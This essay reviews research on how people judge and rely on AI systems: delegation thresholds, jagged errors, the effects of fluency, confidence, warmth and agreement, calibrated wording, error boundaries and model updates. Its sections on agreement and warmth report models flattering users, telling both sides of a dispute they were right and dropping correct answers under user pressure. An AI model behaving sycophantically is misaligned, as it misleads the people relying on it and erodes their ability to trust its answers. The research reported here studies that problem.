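To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates, and showed participants more of those.

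People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one pair that did not, BERT distinguished them about 81 percent of the time. It predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Some of the inferences were wrong. People who saw a correct answer to an economics question about spending and saving became more confident that the model would get a plain arithmetic question right, but Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, answered only the economics question correctly. In a smaller study with chemistry and logic questions, participants predicted other people's answers better than language models' answers, even though they did not know which were which.

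Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. For each question, the score is:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. Confidence in a right answer earns credit, and so does doubt about a wrong one. The number α says how much more it matters to avoid a wrong answer than to get the benefit of a right one. A person who gives the model a question can expect a benefit of b, while one who keeps it avoids an expected loss of α(1 − b). She should therefore delegate when b is at least α(1 − b), which is the same as:

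b ≥ α/(1 + α)

If getting a right answer and avoiding a wrong one matter equally, α is 1 and she should delegate whenever she thinks the model is at least 50 percent likely to be right. If avoiding a wrong answer matters 99 times as much, she should delegate only when she thinks the model is at least 99 percent likely to be right. The table shows the scores of four of the eight models at different thresholds.

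| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 and 90 percent thresholds and the worst at 99 percent, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, went from worst to best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, so when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model may do worse on the questions people choose for it.

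The scores are weak evidence for this. At the 99 percent threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt that the model will answer those questions correctly. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people thought it about 62 percent likely to get them right, and Alpaca's 0.392 means about 61 percent, with the other six models in between. The scores also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may have affected the ranking. Someone who insists on being 99 percent sure would not delegate a question she thinks the model is 62 percent likely to get right, so it's unclear how many wrong answers she would accept from either model.

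The scores also don't reward a model for making fewer mistakes, because Vafa and colleagues divide them by the maximum the model could have earned. Suppose GPT-4 gets 25 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca gets 60 wrong. If people delegated each question with a probability equal to their belief that the model would answer it correctly, they would accept about 16 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. GPT-4 would do much less harm, even though people were slightly more confident about the questions it got wrong. Some of that extra confidence may come from its better record, since people who see more right answers will expect more of them.

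The reversal is also limited evidence because Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's beliefs from a single observed answer, whereas real users see many. The eight models have also long been superseded, and newer ones may fail in different places. The proof holds for any pair of models, but it is not known whether people's choices now make better models do worse.

### Can people learn where a system fails?

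People do not always rely less on a system that fails at easy tasks than on one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But they differed little by difficulty, at 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, and this difference was not statistically significant.

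This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants lost more confidence after easy failures. The errors in the diagram experiment may have been easier to understand because they all fell at one end of the range of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a jagged system if they can see where it fails. For example, people know that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for almost everything else, so it doesn't mislead them.

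The bids also suggest that people learned cautiously from what they saw. If participants cared only about average winnings, bids of 27 and 21 cents for a 50-cent prize imply that they saw a 54 and 42 percent chance of success. These groups had seen the tool succeed 90 and 50 percent of the time, so a 40-point difference in performance produced only a 12-point difference in implied confidence. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to do so or disliked the risk.

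Developers could help by showing where a system is weak. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that providers should report performance separately for each category of task, not just as one benchmark score. An organisation could then work out how well a system would do on its own mix of work. In the calculus example, category scores would solve the problem if the provider listed single-variable calculus separately, but not if it reported one figure for all of mathematics.

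People can also learn some of a system's weaknesses from experience. In the trivia tournaments described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), nine teams of experienced players picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AI teammates could answer some questions on their own, and a team could lose points for their wrong answers, so it could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Teams muted them up to 30 percent more on topics where AI systems were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, which achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

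Even so, 73 percent of the mutings came too late, when the AI teammate might already have lost the team points. These were motivated experts who usually found out immediately whether an answer was right. By contrast, a programmer who lets an AI assistant design an encryption scheme may not learn that it is unsound until somebody breaks it.

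## How does the way a language model talks affect how capable it seems?

A programmer who can't test an encryption scheme has to decide whether to use it based on little more than a language model's answer. That answer may be fluent, confident, detailed and friendly, and may agree with the design she already had in mind. People judge a model's ability partly by such features, even though they aren't direct evidence that the scheme is sound. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as confusing stylistic polish with reliability.

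In ordinary conversations, chatbots often appeal to authority without showing users the evidence behind their claims. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbots' answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 percent of these exchanges but included a web address in only 1.33 percent, though the saved records may have lost some links. In their replies, users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of the answers. Some users who did not may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it.

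Even when checking is easy, people may not notice which answers need it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. A button beside each question opened a web search. Eighty-two participants consulted ordinary websites for every question, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

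### Fluency, confidence and length

Readers tend to treat text that is easy to process as more likely to be true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out that polished prose used to take education and editing, so it was some evidence of the writer's competence. Producing it with a language model takes almost no effort, whether or not the content is right.

Fluency is hard to test alone, because rewriting a text usually changes what it claims. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to doing so. Participants read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. Some read the originals, and others read versions that a chain of AI models had retold about 100 times. Participants rated the retold versions of both texts as more credible, trustworthy and convincing. But the cautious text had also become more assertive, so fluency may not explain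 the whole effect. The retelling also seemed to affect people's ratings more than it affected what they intended to do.

The evidence about confidence and length is better. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and researchers can use these to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, though users usually don't see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with the judgements of people who had read only the model's answer and explanation. It measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50 percent being the score expected from guessing.

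| Questions and model | Score from the model's probabilities | Score from people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models' probabilities showed low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People may judge the models' accuracy better on an ordinary mix of questions. The models are also old, but newer ones could have the same problem if their explanations sound equally confident whatever the probabilities.

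In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They varied the wording independently of the models' real probabilities, so it didn't indicate whether an answer was right. People's confidence in the answers still rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

The researchers also varied the length of GPT-3.5's answers. Long answers had a median of 115 words, short ones 34, and those without an explanation about 9. People had more confidence in longer answers but were no better at telling which were right: they scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none. The lack of reasons in the shortest answers may explain part of the difference in confidence, but people also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and both gave reasons.

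### Warmth

*The Decision to Verify* compared a neutral chatbot with a warm version that gave the same information but added "Amazing question!", emotional language and emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version.

When the chatbot was right, the warm version raised the odds of agreement by an estimated factor of 1.9, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was almost the same size when the chatbot was wrong. Warmth may therefore have made people readier to accept any answer, right or wrong, rather than specifically encouraging over-reliance. It had no significant effect on their accuracy.

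A later experiment by the same researchers, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), found no such effect. They asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive and did not detectably change people's decisions. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, however it addressed them. The researchers designed the scenario to have no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not necessarily over-reliance. Together, the two experiments give only weak evidence that a warm manner makes people rely on a model more.

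If people take a language model's warmth as a sign of competence, they may trust it more when it is less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. Training them to be warm raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions.

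### Agreement

A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them when it should not. In experiments about conflicts between people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's capability, reliability and morals.

Someone who is confident in her view has some reason to think better of an adviser who agrees with her, since the adviser is probably right. This reasoning fails if the adviser would also have agreed with the opposite view. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same conflict from opposing sides. In 25 percent of the pairs, the model told both narrators that they were not in the wrong.

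Naveed and Fain also gave the model instructions that changed how readily it agreed. One version put accuracy first, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. The default version had no special instructions. The table shows each version's accuracy on a general-knowledge test with neutral questions and on a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a different answer.

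| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Final accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 82% |
| Default | 54% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% |

The four versions had nearly the same general knowledge, but they differed greatly in whether they kept to a correct answer. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5, while those who used the default rated theirs at 4.26. People also found the accuracy-first version the least respectful and least satisfying of the four.

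The policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, were matters of opinion. Participants never saw which version was more accurate, so the result doesn't show that they knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, and people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Still, they put less trust in the version that was most likely to hold to a correct answer when a user pushed back.

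More agreement does not always make a model more convincing. People did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users often. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people's ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or supportive, but fell when support became excessive. Obvious flattery may therefore inflate a model's apparent ability less than moderate agreement, which is harder to notice.

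### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

A model that always gives an answer may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the language model was almost always wrong.

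In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI advice and 6 percent when they could ask for it. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically. Some participants in it also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. The table shows the results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two figures.

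| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no payment | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Advice, no payment | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No advice, payment for accuracy | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Advice, payment for accuracy | 14% | 79% | 7% |

The share of right answers fell from 27 percent without the advice to 7 percent with it, so some participants must have followed the model on questions they could have answered correctly themselves. Payment doubled the share of right answers among those who saw the advice, but it did not bring back most of the "I don't know" answers. With these payments, a person should answer only if she thinks she is more likely right than wrong. On average, participants with advice would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for those without it.

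One of the five experiments also measured confidence. Without payment, people's average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100 when they had no advice and 75.9 when they could get it. With payment, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. In the experiments where people had to ask for advice, payment made them ask somewhat less often.

These results do not show that AI advice does more harm than good, because the researchers designed the advice to be wrong. Some stronger models often answered all but one question correctly. Participants also got no feedback that could have shown them the model was bad at this kind of question. And when a wrong answer carried no penalty, they had little reason not to try the model's suggestion, although that doesn't explain why they became so confident in it.

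The experiments also compared having an answer with having none, so they didn't test whether a confident answer affects people differently from a hesitant one. Marcoccia and colleagues think fluency may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough, but they acknowledge that people may instead have trusted the model or found it easier to commit to an answer once one was available. Length is an unlikely explanation because the researchers told the model to answer briefly.

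### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used advice that was sometimes right, so its benefits can be compared with its harms. They gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale and a confident tone.

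In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the AI system solved 45.8 percent of them. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, whether or not they consulted it. Participants who consulted it followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The idea is close to automation bias, but they apply it more broadly, to people who stop reasoning for themselves. The 80 percent figure overstates how many people the AI system misled, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8 percent without the AI system to 31.5 percent, is a better measure of the harm. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove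 that someone failed to think about it, since they may have examined the rationale and found it convincing.

The AI system's answers were right about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall. That is 5 points more than people without it, even though the system was no more reliable than a coin toss. If people responded in the same way to a system that was right a share q of the time, they would do better with it than without it when

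31.5 + 39.5q > 45.8

which means whenever it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. People who rely on an AI system uncritically can therefore still gain from it. But their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Participants with access rated their confidence at 77.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for those without it, and getting more wrong answers from the system did not significantly lower it.

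One of the other two experiments limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle. This reduced their accuracy, but there was no reliable sign that it changed how well they distinguished the system's good advice from its bad advice. The other experiment paid people for right answers and gave them immediate feedback. Those who consulted the system rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, up from 20 percent, and followed its correct answers slightly more often, so their resolution improved and they didn't just trust the system less overall. Because payment and feedback were introduced together, their effects can't be separated, but the film experiments suggest that payment alone has a limited effect.

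Participants with more trust in AI consulted it more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject the wrong answers, perhaps because they could check the reasoning themselves.

### Making a model's wording informative

People respond to how confident a model sounds, so developers could make its expressions of confidence more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea by analyzing only the cases in their data where the wording happened to match the model's probabilities, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant saw only matched wording, so this was a simulation, and people might respond even more strongly once they learned that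 the wording was reliable.

However, better judgement did not lead to more correct answers. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33 percent of the time, while the model's would have been right 39 percent. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better alternative, such as their own knowledge, a reference book or the option of leaving the question unanswered.

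Hedging every answer would not help a user decide which ones to rely on. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang cite a study of a search engine based on a language model, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made people less inclined to trust the system and less likely to agree with its answers. That would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust.

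A model could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as those in the table from Steyvers and colleagues, it might decline 20 of the 40 it would get wrong and 10 of the 60 it would get right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Accuracy when it answers |
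|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Declines doubtful questions | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% |

By declining to answer some questions, the cautious model gives the user 10 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good. But on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, the cautious model would score 50 and the model that guesses would score 60, so a developer who used that test to choose between them would pick the one that guesses.

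Disclosing a model's limits can help in a similar way if the disclosure is specific. A general notice that the model makes mistakes, like an overall accuracy figure, doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. In the film experiments, a more useful warning would have been that the model had learned mostly from online text, which seldom mentions such visual details. Biswas and Lin found that users in real conversations were somewhat more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after an answer that expressed uncertainty, but they were also more likely to disagree outright. Their data can't show that the wording caused either response, because models may express more uncertainty when users would have questioned the answer anyway.

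Instructions can make a model's behaviour more informative, but only to a degree. Naveed and Fain wrote accuracy-first instructions that raised the model's final accuracy under pressure from 60 to 82 percent. In another test, they asked the model for feedback on the same piece of work with and without a statement from the user that she really liked it. When the two responses differed, the one given with the statement was more positive 95 percent of the time by default and 65 percent of the time under the accuracy-first instructions. For an unbiased model, the figure would be about 50 percent.

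## Does knowing how a system works help people delegate well?

Suppose a program summarises reports but reads only their first 50 pages. One user has tried it on dozens of short reports and got a good summary every time, so she gives it an 80-page report. The program writes a fluent summary that leaves out the last 30 pages, including the main recommendation on page 70. She could check every sentence of the summary against the report and find no mistake. Another user knows that the program stops at page 50, so she reads the last 30 pages herself or has the program summarise the report in two 40-page parts.

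The first user's trust is consistent with everything she has seen, and a hundred more short reports would only have strengthened it, whereas the second user can predict a failure without having observed it.

Knowing the limit also saves work. If 100 out of 1,000 reports run past 50 pages, the second user needs to check only those 100 for missing pages, while the first would have to check all 1,000. But the program may have other weaknesses, such as skipping tables, and a user who thinks she knows where it fails may stop looking for them.

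### Four kinds of understanding

A user can understand the summariser in at least four ways, which are not equally useful to her.

| What she understands | Example | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | The program passes a fixed amount of text to a language model and discards the rest | Work out that long reports may be a problem |
| The limits | It reads only the first 50 pages | Sort reports by length before using it |
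| The pattern of errors | Its summaries of long reports often lack the conclusions | Look up the conclusions of long reports herself |
| The intended use | Its designers built it for news articles and short briefings | Be wary of using it for anything else |

Researchers often use the term "mental model" to cover knowledge of a system's mechanism, limits, intended use and pattern of errors. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and when it fails. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that researchers use the concept inconsistently, so two experiments on whether understanding helps may have taught people quite different things. In Lee and See's scheme, the mechanism and limits belong to process, the intended use belongs to purpose, and the pattern of errors is a detailed form of performance.

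To decide what to delegate, the user needs a rule she can apply before the program starts work. Knowing the program's limit gives her one directly, but if she knows only the mechanism, she has to infer the rule correctly. For example, if she knows that the program discards some text but not how much, she can't tell whether 40 pages is safe. Knowing the intended use helps her recognize when she is doing something the designers did not plan for, although the program may still do it well.

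Knowing how a system works helps most with failures that nobody has listed. To foresee that the autopilot's alarm on the *Royal Majesty* could fail just when the GPS did, the officers would have had to know not only that the GPS sometimes lost its signal, but also that the autopilot estimates the ship's position in the same way as a GPS receiver that has lost its signal.

### Learning where a system fails

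A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes knowing this boundary from knowing how the system works, and tests how well people learn the boundary. Participants recruited online played a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line. An imaginary AI system called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Participants could accept Marvin's judgement, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing.

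If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting its judgement pays on average when

4p > 16(1 − p)

which means when p is above 80 percent. Participants had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

On average, participants learned when to distrust Marvin. For one participant, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to distrust it on those too, made another mistake on a small red circle, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions before about the 45th object, though someone who knew Marvin's weakness could have explained it to her in one sentence.

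People scored better when a single rule described Marvin's errors ("red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circular"). They generally scored worse when the objects had more features. They also had more trouble learning from errors that followed a rule only loosely. In one version, Marvin was wrong on 85 percent of one kind of object and always right on the rest, and the share of participants making the correct choice rose over time. In another, Marvin was also wrong on 15 percent of the remaining objects, and the share choosing correctly stayed close to half.

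Part of that difference may come from the payments. When Marvin was always right outside its weak area, accepting its judgement there earned 4 cents each time. When it was wrong on 15 percent of those objects, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1), so participants had much less to gain from learning the error boundary. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

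Nobody told the participants how Marvin worked. People can therefore learn what to delegate from performance alone if they find out immediately whether each answer was right and the errors follow a simple pattern. A user of the summariser has neither advantage until somebody notices the missing pages.

A system with predictable errors can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose one system gets 920 cases out of 1,000 right and its errors follow no pattern. Another gets 900 right, and all its errors fall in a group of 100 cases that the user can recognise. By herself, she would get 80 percent of any group of cases right. With the first system, her best option is to accept every answer, which gives 920 correct answers. With the second, she can do the group of 100 herself and reach 980. She would still do better with the second system if she recognised only some of those 100 cases, as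 long as she recognised more than a quarter of them and didn't mistake other cases for them.

Lee and See similarly suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be preferable to automation people can't understand. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so it is hard to say how much accuracy is worth giving up for a simpler error pattern in real work.

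### When an update moves the errors

A user's knowledge of a system can become outdated when the developer changes the system. Suppose the developer of the second system in the example releases an update that gets 950 cases right. The new version handles all 100 of the old difficult cases but makes mistakes on 50 others that the old version got right. The user, who doesn't know this, keeps doing the old difficult cases herself and accepts the system's answers on the rest.

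| | System alone | User and system together |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 | 980 |
| Update, user keeps her old rule | 950 | 930 |
| Update, user learns the new errors | 950 | 990 |

The system gets 50 more cases right than before, but the user and the system together get 50 fewer right. She over-relies on the system in the 50 cases where it is newly wrong and under-relies on it in the 100 cases it has learned to handle. She would do better if she had never learned the old error boundary and had accepted all of the system's output.

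Bansal and colleagues report this kind of loss in an earlier experiment, where updating to a more accurate system could make people and the system perform worse together. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the update keeps 850 of the old version's 900 correct answers, so its compatibility is 94 percent. Even with compatibility that high, the few new errors can do damage if they fall where the user has stopped checking.

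The same researchers' *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested standard machine learning methods in three high-stakes fields and found that they do not produce compatible updates. It proposes training new versions with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate, so the developer has to balance the two. The penalty makes most sense when users have learned the old system's errors well. Users who accept every recommendation lose nothing when the errors change, and would benefit more from the most accurate update.

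Someone who knows how a system works may adapt to an update more easily, but only if she hears about it. If the summariser's developer raises its limit from 50 pages to 200 and announces the change, she can stop splitting 80-page reports at once. Without the announcement, she will keep splitting them unnecessarily.

### Being told and finding out

People seem to cope well with faults they know about in advance. Riley found in 1994 that people will rely on automation with a known fault, and Lee and See cite two other studies with similar results. In one, training helped air traffic controllers match their trust to the reliability of decision aids that worked better in some situations than in others. In the other, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was not completely reliable divided their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data.

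Advance knowledge can also prevent trust from falling too far. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (2013), Beggiato and Krems studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. Fifty-one people drove the same simulated motorway three times over six weeks. Beforehand, one group read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and the rest read one that included problems that never occurred.

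All three groups of drivers used the same system, but trust rose steadily among those with the correct description and fell without recovering among those with the idealised one. The system's performance record contradicted the idealised description. These drivers lost trust much as people did in Dzindolet's earlier work when they expected perfect automation and stopped using it after seeing it fail.

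With experience, drivers' mental models also moved towards the correct description of the system, and drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never met. This was an improvement for those who had read about imaginary problems. But drivers may forget a real problem in the same way if it occurs only once in 10,000 miles, so reading about it once, when the car is new, may offer little protection by the time it happens.

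Showing people a failure during training is one way to make it more memorable. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and suggested fixes. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one study (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) and 75 percent in another. Those who followed it generally had not checked the aid's diagnoses properly. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, had a stronger tendency to skip checks.

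Seeing a failure may have made people more cautious in general without teaching them which diagnoses to doubt. Caution is useful in this kind of task because people can check a diagnosis against other readings. In the version of the simulator that Manzey and colleagues used, participants could confirm most faults by opening two to four displays for ten seconds each. But they also had to know which displays to open and what a leaking valve would look like on them, which requires knowledge of the life-support system rather than the aid. Someone without that knowledge could be very suspicious of the aid and still fail to catch a wrong diagnosis.

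In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of reliable performance did. The results also suggested that people follow wrong advice from an automated aid for different reasons. Some do not open all the relevant displays, some discount readings that contradict the aid, and some look at the readings without taking them in. Knowing the aid's limits could give people a reason to open the displays and believe them, but it is less clear how it would help those who look at the readings without taking them in.

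Practice at the task itself can help, even without new information about the automation. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engines while participants did other tasks. Participants who took over the monitoring by hand for 10 minutes were substantially better afterwards at noticing the automation's failures.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the benefit of seeing failures if training makes people check more often but some still follow wrong advice. A company that trains its operators can reasonably expect fewer errors but would be unwise to remove other safeguards.

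### Knowing why a system errs

An explanation for a system's errors can also make people trust it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues showed people slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. Across three studies, participants initially trusted the aid, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids unless they learned why the aid might err. Learning this increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

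The same explanation could therefore correct under-reliance on a good aid and cause over-reliance on a bad one. Whether people should trust an aid more after hearing why it errs depends on whether they can recognise the cause when it is present. Suppose an aid judges 90 slides and its weakness is that it mistakes shadows for soldiers. It gets all 30 slides with misleading shadows wrong and 54 of the other 60 right, so its accuracy is 60 percent overall but 90 percent on slides without misleading shadows.

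Someone who can spot the misleading shadows should trust the aid more than before on clear slides and ignore it on the rest, but someone who can't should still expect it to have a 60 percent chance of being right on any slide. If the second person trusts it more because its errors now seem understandable, a true explanation has made her judgement worse. Her trust has risen without gaining resolution, as it did for the people in Behzad and colleagues' experiment who learned only the system's overall accuracy.

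Describing how a system works can have a similar effect. *From Use to Oversight* reports an experiment in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Some had read a description of what the assistant does, and others of how it works. The researchers had set the assistant to occasionally make ungrammatical suggestions. People who had read how it works understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

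The sample was small, and knowing how an assistant produces text doesn't help a writer identify which of its suggestions are ungrammatical. Participants could have caught those errors by reading carefully, whatever they knew about the assistant, but understanding it better may have made them feel less need to do so. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, cite another experiment in which people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

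These results weaken the case for teaching people about mechanisms in general, but they do not affect the summariser example. The second user's knowledge is useful because it lets her identify the reports that will cause trouble by counting their pages. A lecture on how language models process text that didn't mention page 50 might well have made her more impressed with the program without helping her use it better.

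### Knowing the limit and not acting on it

People who know a system's specific limits may still fail to act on that knowledge. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable but imperfect self-driving system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the system would not avoid. The researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

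According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed could see the object but did not understand that they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. They had heard that the system had limits, but had then watched it drive well for half an hour. That experience seems to have influenced them more than the instructions when they had only seconds to decide. The other 55 drivers avoided the object, and the crash rate alone doesn't show how many of them would have hit it without the instructions. The experiment therefore shows that instructions were not enough to prevent every crash, but it doesn't show that they were useless.

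Knowing about a limit protects a person only if several things go right. She has to remember the limit, recognise that it applies to the case in front of her, and act in time. If r is the chance that she remembers it, s the chance that she then recognises the case, and a the chance that she then acts in time, the chance that she avoids the failure is

r × s × a

With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, she avoids about 50 percent of the failures. Better teaching that made her certain to remember the limit would raise this to 56 percent. Giving her more time instead, increasing a from 0.7 to 0.9, would raise it to 65 percent. Lessons about the limit help most when people don't yet know about it.

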